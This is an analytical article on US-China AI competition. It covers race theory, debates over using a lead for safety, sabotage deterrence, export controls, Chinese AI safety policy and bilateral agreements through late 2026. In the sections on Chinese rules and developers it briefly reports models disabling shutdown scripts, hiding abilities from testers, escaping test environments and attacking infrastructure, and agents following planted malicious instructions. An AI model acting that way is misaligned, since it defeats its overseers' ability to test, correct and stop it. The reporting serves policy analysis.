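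A careless developer can cause a disaster even if it loses the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a version in which overall safety depends on both teams. Each team then has less reason to be careful, because its rival gets part of the benefit of its caution and can undo that benefit by being careless. When both teams affect safety equally and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, they choose a level of safety that is half what it would otherwise be at full enmity, and a fifth lower at an enmity of 0.4. Having a careful American developer in the lead is therefore not full protection if a developer a few months behind releases a similar model with fewer safeguards.

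### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Amodei has made the best-known case that a race can make AI more dangerous. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, because AI has so much economic and military value. With a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. He saw two ways to stay ahead, going faster or holding China back. He wanted to hold China back with export controls, because going faster would leave less time to be careful. He added that this plan might turn out to be futile.

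Amodei's position is narrower than racing as most people understand it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies two priorities in the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do. One is to avoid any rule that slows one's own developers, and the other is to slow everyone else's. Amodei rejects the first and accepts the second. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also argues against the first, disputing the claim that a country becomes more secure by pressing ahead without safety measures. Advocates of that claim can cite an old theory that a far stronger power deters war because nobody dares to fight it, but deterring rivals does not protect a country from its own AI system going wrong.

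The American lead in models is too short to provide the extra time Amodei wants. He suggested using a quarter of a two-year lead, but a quarter of a seven-month lead is less than eight weeks. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend). He thought the same proposal had made little sense in 2023, because studying the models available then to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His plan would first put outside evaluators inside each company and have companies in democracies agree on limits. Because a year or two is longer than the whole American lead, the plan ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

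Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even that is too little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably can't do it without China. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then try to negotiate. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) takes the opposite view, which is more common in Washington.

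Parrack tries to avoid the problem by measuring the lead in compute. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much as China, a lead worth several years. Epoch's count puts the ratio at seven. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, but he estimates that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The laboratory could therefore match its rival's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

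The argument is promising but depends on how well compute converts into progress. Chinese models have stayed close behind, which suggests that it has converted poorly so far. Parrack expects this to improve as AI does more of the research. He also concedes that China could erase much of the lead by stealing a model's weights or copying research secrets, and he wants to use part of the extra time to guard against this. However, a follower that relies on distilling the leader's models would also slow down somewhat if the leader did.

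### Have the leaders spent any of their lead?

For most of the time since 2022 there is little sign that they have, and neither Biden nor Trump required it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but agreed that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Smith (2026) quotes both in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

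Anthropic took a clearer step that November, when it delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety-related projects. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, close to the share Amodei had once proposed using. Amodei said that no incident had forced the delay.

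How much time it bought is another matter. Lifland's model puts the effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He is more impressed by a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying 14 days. By his estimates:

| Waiting period, applied throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
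|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right and China does not slow down at all, the longer waiting period would use up at least half of a seven-month lead. That would be a sacrifice no government has yet asked for. The shorter one would use up much less, and the time is useful only if Anthropic's safety work produces results in it.

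OpenAI's lost weeks are weaker evidence of restraint, because the company lost at least some of them as a result of its systems misbehaving. Amodei described using a lead to prevent an accident, which is different from stopping after one.

The argument for holding a lead tends to leave out that leading can also speed up rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes the strategy a bad one, because rivals copy Anthropic's speed along with its precautions, which he considers inadequate. The same could be true of countries. Each American advance gives China a target, and published research and distillation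 give China some help in reaching it.

### A race that defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a more radical objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They start from the belief, held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, the country that is behind has good reason to attack before the leader finishes. A hurried developer may lose control of what it builds, and a government that did keep control would hold more power than its own democracy could check. The belief that motivates the race therefore also implies that racing is extremely dangerous, so both governments would do better to hold back together if each could trust the other to do the same.

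This argument doesn't apply to someone who expects AI to bring large but ordinary advantages, though that person also has less reason to race. A stronger objection is that China may race whatever the United States does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how this belief can keep both sides racing. In the paper's model, players race however large the potential disaster, because coming second is so bad for them. A government that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway doesn't avoid the disaster by holding back. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the laggard sometimes accepts defeat because it expects the winner to be fairly careful. Much therefore depends on whether each government believes that the other's developers take precautions.

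In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter an AI race. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would disable the project, first through spying and covert interference with training, then through cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort, with missiles. Knowing this, no state would try. They thought the great powers were already in this situation, and wanted governments to make it more stable, for instance by building large data centres far from cities.

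The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a government relying on sabotage has to act beforehand, against a project it may not be able to see. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether the AI inside has begun to improve itself. Sabotage might also only delay a project, since a developer with copies of its model's weights and other data centres can start again. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the scheme needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence.

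The possibility of sabotage also conflicts with the idea that a lead makes AI safer. If Beijing believed that superintelligence would be decisive, a growing American lead would give it a stronger reason to strike, and it might attack during the time that Amodei wants to spend on safety. If the lead is not decisive, the threat of sabotage is hardly needed. These predictions are uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers it very hard to say how superintelligent systems would affect international relations, because both the technology and societies' responses to it are unknown.

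### Is it really a race?

All these arguments assume that two countries are racing towards the same goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 about the language of an AI race, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). He thinks American companies and officials have exaggerated the evidence that China is sprinting towards superintelligence, and that this story has been used to argue against regulation in the United States. Finding out what Chinese leaders want from AI requires studying Chinese policy, not models of a race.

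Others accept the rivalry but question how much a lead would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". The claim doesn't specify which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be or how long it would last. Nor does it explain how a slightly better model would overcome advantages in manufacturing, energy or alliances. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders in AI can shape the rules for it. That is a reason to prefer an American lead, but a much weaker one than the fear of military domination.

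The difference matters because such talk affects enmity. An official who calls second place a catastrophe is in effect setting e close to 1, where a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If losing would be unpleasant but bearable, the same lead allows far more caution. Exaggerating the stakes can therefore make a race more dangerous even when neither side's technology has changed. But a government that talks of a race only to win funding or defeat a bill might act more carefully than it sounds, if its rival does not take it at its word.

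Even if the talk of a race with China ended, AI companies would still be racing each other. Coxon's complaint was about two companies in San Francisco. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk welcomed the proposal. Karpf grants that Amodei's worry may be genuine but doesn't think the leading company should set the pace for the others. The United States could set the pace for all of them by law without China's agreement, though opponents would say this gave China the lead.

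## How does Beijing see American strategy and AI risk?

Chinese leaders' public view of American policy has changed little since 2022. They say the chip controls are meant to hold China down. Their view of AI risk is harder to establish because they have reasons to talk about safety besides concern about the risk.

### Controls as containment

In March 2023, five months after BIS issued its first broad chip controls, Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese leaders seldom name the United States in such speeches. They more often complain that Washington "overstretches" national security, meaning that it calls ordinary commerce a threat in order to restrict it. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked other countries to oppose this practice in AI, according to China's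 Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

Some Chinese analysts also complain that American policy on export controls is unreliable. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a trade research academy, told Global Times in November 2026 that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Washington's reversals over the H20 chip in 2025 support his point. Researchers at Fudan University were more hopeful after Trump visited China in May 2026. They thought the controls were moving from blanket refusal to selective approval, since about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200.

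Beijing's reading of American strategy is largely accurate for AI chips, since US export controls cover civilian buyers and Washington has set no limit on the lead it wants. It is less accurate for the economy as a whole, because the controls do not restrict most trade.

### Discouraging Nvidia purchases

In April 2025, Xi devoted a Politburo study session to AI for the first time since 2018. He called for better Chinese AI chips and software, according to CSET's translation of the official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

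Beijing has since protected the market for those chips by discouraging foreign ones. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged "back doors" in the chip. The CAC cited American proposals to put location tracking in exported chips, which Congress was considering in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China.

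Beijing treated the H200 similarly at first. The Commerce Department had issued licences, but reportedly no H200s had reached China by the May 2026 summit because the Communist Party restricted purchases (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). The restrictions seem to have loosened later, since Nvidia was shipping licensed chips, including H200s, until November.

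Turning away chips that Chinese developers need makes sense for Beijing if Washington might cut off the supply again, and every order that goes to Huawei helps it improve. But this hurts the companies waiting for compute, and some are testing alternatives. In June 2026, China Mobile's Hubei branch and Huawei tested an Ascend system on a live telecoms network, using it for long inputs, a task that suits the H200's fast memory.

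### Gallium, rare earths and the truce at Busan

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics. It also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking tools.

China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium exports in July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its restrictions on DUV machines. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. The resulting shortage closed a Ford plant in Chicago for a week, and American officials were soon negotiating to restore the supply of magnets.

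The most serious confrontation came that autumn:

- **29 September 2025:** BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. This covered thousands of subsidiaries that BIS had never named.
- **30 September:** The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese parent was on the Entity List. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers began to run short.
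- **9 October:** China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths.
- **10 October:** Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "critical software" from 1 November.
- **25–26 October:** Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated a framework for a deal in Kuala Lumpur.
- **30 October:** Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce.

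The 9 October rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Chinese officials would have decided case by case whether to license rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, or for research on AI with potential military uses. Rules this elaborate take time to draft, so China had probably prepared them before the American move on 29 September, which may have affected their timing more than their content.

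Under the truce, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on affiliates and halved its 20% tariff over fentanyl. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium to the United States but kept the April licensing system for rare earths. The United States kept its chip controls. In September 2026, the two governments discussed extending the truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

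China has since proposed controls on AI technology itself. A draft published on 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), it would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws.

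Chinese analysts told the Global Times that China now exports technology as well as importing it and must keep its core technologies from leaking. That explains the proposed controls on chip design and sensitive models. The controls on hacking tools could also reduce a danger to other countries. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the proposal came out while Beijing and Washington were making progress on AI safety and an incident notification system.

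### What Xi has said about AI risk

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese policy on AI *anquan* can cover a model that escapes control, a data leak or a chatbot that criticises the Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals are central to how the state understands the term, and that freer societies would consider parts of that understanding unsafe.

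Xi's own remarks have become more specific. In April 2025 he called for AI laws and for monitoring of the technology's risks. At a Politburo session in January 2026, he warned about loss of control while discussing future technologies generally. He applied the warning to AI in his July speech in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk. On 19 November, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

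Arcesati doubts that this shows the same worry about alignment that many Western researchers have. An essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the Shanghai speech described human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power in a world full of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they were well behind, she says, officials thought the dangers of frontier models were distant and that regulating applications was enough. The dangers became harder to dismiss as Chinese models approached the frontier.

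### Rules and standards

China already checks AI models before the public can use them, mainly for content. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the public have had to assess their models and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if the services could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Much of the testing covers political content.

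China addresses extreme AI risks mostly through nonbinding documents. The main one is an AI safety framework that TC260, a national standards committee, prepared under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the 2025 version was not binding but might preview standards and possibly regulations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows that Chinese officials follow the same research as their Western counterparts. The committee says AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and asks whether humans might lose the ability to predict and control its progress. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments into real systems. It also calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic risks.

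The same document makes innovation the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls as an AI safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. This is a reasonable concern for Chinese data centre operators, but it means the document groups a complaint about American policy with risks such as models deceiving their testers.

Officials are building some of the capacity that stricter rules would need. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reports that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed testing institution, has added frontier risks to its benchmark. CAICT also invites companies to register for its safety tests (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

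Much of the immediate work concerns AI agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes an official report that proposes eight new standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. These mostly address data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though the report also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

Not all official advisers give loss of control a high priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank ranked it medium to low because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. The Supreme People's Court has also been fairly lenient toward AI providers. Its opinion requires people harmed by AI software to show that the provider was at fault, though the official commentary says that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya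 (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies have been slower to adopt safety policies than to sign pledges. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. But only nine of 857 AI releases, about 1%, had a public risk assessment before launch, according to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. Companies may have tested more models without publishing the results, and the 857 releases presumably include many small models that pose little danger.

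American tests have also found weaknesses in Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department's CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

Chinese practice changed in the second half of 2026. In August the Beijing developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason before (ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). The company also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. By 22 October anyone could download the weights. A delay of about two months gives defenders time to fix software flaws, but TC260 acknowledges that users may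 remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy.

Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a risk management policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Another developer, MiniMax, held back some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to approved Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had broken encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness and attacked the company's infrastructure. Ma (2026) reports both decisions in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

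These precautions are strongest against misuse, especially hacking. Concordia AI, which tests frontier models independently, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk measures had risen several-fold, as listed in its *AI Safety in China* (2026). Companies have more commercial reason to stop their models from attacking customers than to study a danger that has not yet cost them money.

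### A Chinese plan for global governance

Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Premier Li Qiang followed it in July 2025 with a 13-point action plan, which ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes as practical steps to carry out the initiative. Three days earlier, Trump had published an AI plan that promised American dominance. China's plan called AI an "international public good" and supported common standards through existing international bodies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* described the Chinese plan's safety proposals as detailed but said it was unclear how China would implement them.

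Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

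The agreement says AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", but Xi's specific promises the next day were about development. He offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, regional centres for AI applications, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that China is using the organisation to compete with the United States over global governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. She said China's earlier technology organisations have not been very successful, though she thinks this offer is more attractive than most. Governments that cannot afford American frontier models may accept it without caring much about the rivalry.

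### Is the concern about risk real?

Some American analysts think Beijing's interest in AI safety is mainly strategic. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that China would not negotiate in good faith and recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on chips. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, said that Beijing had used talks under Biden mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise (Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026)). Listing export controls as a safety risk also fits this view, because it makes safety an argument for lifting them.

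Others think the concern is real and growing. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk had become more concrete by 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers are preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. Xi's January warning is better evidence of this concern than his Shanghai speech, because he gave it to senior officials at home. MiniMax's tests also described the dangers of Chinese models in some detail, which a government interested only in its image would have little reason to do.

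Both readings can be partly right, since a government can fear AI-driven cyberattacks and also use that fear to win influence or ask for chips. The public evidence that Beijing is concerned is strongest on hacking and misbehaving AI agents, which already cause trouble. It is weaker on loss of control, where China has published more guidance than binding rules.

Better evidence would come from decisions that require Beijing to sacrifice something. Funding for conferences proves little, but chips are scarce in China, so giving a safety laboratory thousands of them would mean taking them from developers. Enforcement would be just as informative. Z.ai and MiniMax presented their restrictions as their own decisions, but by refusing to register a popular model because it could help someone make a weapon, the CAC would be putting safety ahead of a Chinese company's success.

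The choice of negotiators is harder to interpret. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the CAC played only supporting roles in earlier AI talks. It argues that Beijing valued those talks mainly as a way to steady relations, as it had with climate talks. In September 2026 the two governments held their AI dialogue within their trade talks, where either side can easily trade a concession on safety for one on tariffs or chips. This is weak evidence about China's priorities in particular, because the US Treasury Secretary led the American side. A Chinese delegation that included engineers who test models, and had the authority to discuss their results, would suggest a more serious interest in the risks.

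## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI risk?

China has joined the United States in several declarations about the dangers of AI since 2023. The two governments have also held talks on the subject, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

These results differ in strength. A statement commits a government only to a view. A meeting lets officials question each other, but nothing may follow. A working mechanism is a procedure that named officials on both sides know how to use. A binding duty is one that a government would breach by doing nothing. Washington and Beijing have accepted no binding duty on AI, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union accepted one on nuclear weapons in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war.

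| Date | Place | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Both sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Statement |
| November 2023 | Woodside | Biden and Xi agree that officials will discuss AI risk | Statement |
| March and July 2024 | United Nations | Each co-sponsors the other's resolution | Statement |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials hold one round of talks | Meeting |
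| November 2024 | Lima | Both affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement |
| February 2025 | Paris | China signs the declaration and the United States refuses | No joint result |
| October 2025 | Busan | Trump and Xi agree a trade truce | No joint result on AI |
| May 2026 | Beijing | China announces a new AI dialogue after the summit | Statement |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Trade negotiators hold the first AI dialogue | Meeting |
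| 24–25 September 2026 | Washington | Both agree to a continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Mechanism on paper |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi discuss AI, and an American official reports an understanding on its military use | Meeting, with a statement from one side |

### Bletchley and Woodside

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They promised to study the risks together but did not commit to any specific task. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, both spoke at the summit's opening.

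On the second day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies, which included the United States but not China, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement that the United States supported. The most lasting product of these summits is an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both countries nominated advisers for its first edition.

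Biden and Xi met two weeks after Bletchley, on 15 November, in Woodside, California. They agreed that their governments would hold talks about the risks of advanced AI. They also restored the military contacts that China had cut in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. A Hong Kong newspaper had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, but the leaders made none at Woodside.

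### Geneva and the United Nations

The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans described their approach to AI safety and complained that China was misusing the technology. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

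The two delegations issued no joint statement, though each government called the talks constructive. In August Jake Sullivan and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold a second round at an appropriate time. It had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. On 21 March the Assembly adopted the American resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, but they are not binding and do not cover military AI.

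The Chinese resolution also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Beijing can cite that phrase against US chip controls, while Washington can support it and still say the controls are about security. Each government could therefore endorse the other's text without changing any policy.

Washington and Beijing have since diverged at the UN. In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the appointments.

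### Human control of nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently. In May, an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to make the nuclear commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made.

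The Lima agreement is the clearest the two countries have reached on AI risk so far, because both governments published it and their accounts of the sentence on nuclear weapons mean much the same thing. But it is only a statement, and the governments did not define human control or set up a way to check compliance.

The commitment is also narrow. It rules out a computer that launches missiles by itself, which neither government is known to have wanted, but it does not cover the systems that leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under way. If AI software produced a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov caught in 1983, a president could order a launch in response without breaking the commitment, because a human would have made the decision.

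### Paris and Busan

The new US administration took a different approach at the next AI summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. China, represented by Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, signed the final declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI with about 60 other countries and organisations, but the United States and Britain did not. The declaration contained little about catastrophic risk, so the American refusal was a smaller setback for safety than it might appear, but it ended the run of texts that both China and the United States had signed.

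AI risk hardly came up when Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that AI was one of several areas where the two countries could cooperate, along with fighting telecoms fraud and infectious disease. The White House's summary of the results covered rare earths, soybeans, fentanyl and tariffs, but did not mention AI.

Both governments did endorse a declaration at the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI but contained no concrete commitments.

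### Conferences on military AI

A separate series of conferences deals with military uses of AI, and both governments have come to support it less. In The Hague in February 2023, both endorsed a "call to action" for responsible military AI. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, supported a more detailed blueprint, but China declined. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

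China has also stayed out of the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have joined. In December that year, the United States voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons and China abstained.

In a 2022 paper to the UN, China supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. To be banned, a weapon would have to be lethal, work without any human intervention, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and learn to exceed what its makers expected. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch would not be banned. The Pentagon's policy also allows autonomous weapons, provided that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Both armed forces can therefore accept a general principle of human control and still develop most of the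 weapons they want.

### From Beijing to New York

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By then, Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears that AI could find weaknesses in important software faster than anyone could repair them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the chief US negotiator with China, said that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he expected Google and OpenAI to make leaps similar to Mythos, and that he described the Treasury's work with the 11 largest American banks to fix vulnerabilities. The Treasury therefore has a practical interest in AI safety in addition to Bessent's role in the negotiations.

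Bessent wanted to use the talks to write American practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world", rather than to hold an equal exchange. After the visit, China announced a new dialogue on AI between the two governments, but it did not begin for four months.

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a means of communication rather than a treaty. Greer said the talks did not cover controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

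The Chinese account was much shorter. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the trade talks in some detail but gives AI only one sentence and doesn't mention the American proposal. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. The two sides agreed to discuss AI again but set no date, place or format.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times. The foreign ministry had led the earlier talks in Geneva, which were outside that mechanism. The commerce ministry also said follow-up work would continue under the same mechanism.

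### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump met on 24 September. Their governments published separate summaries rather than a joint text. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets it beside the version from China's State Council. The substance is nearly the same, but there are several differences:

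| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Scope of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The difference in names goes beyond translation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Whether or not Xi agreed, Chinese officials have kept to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese summary uses it, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses it for both the dialogue and the channel, and Xi used it again when he met Trump in November.

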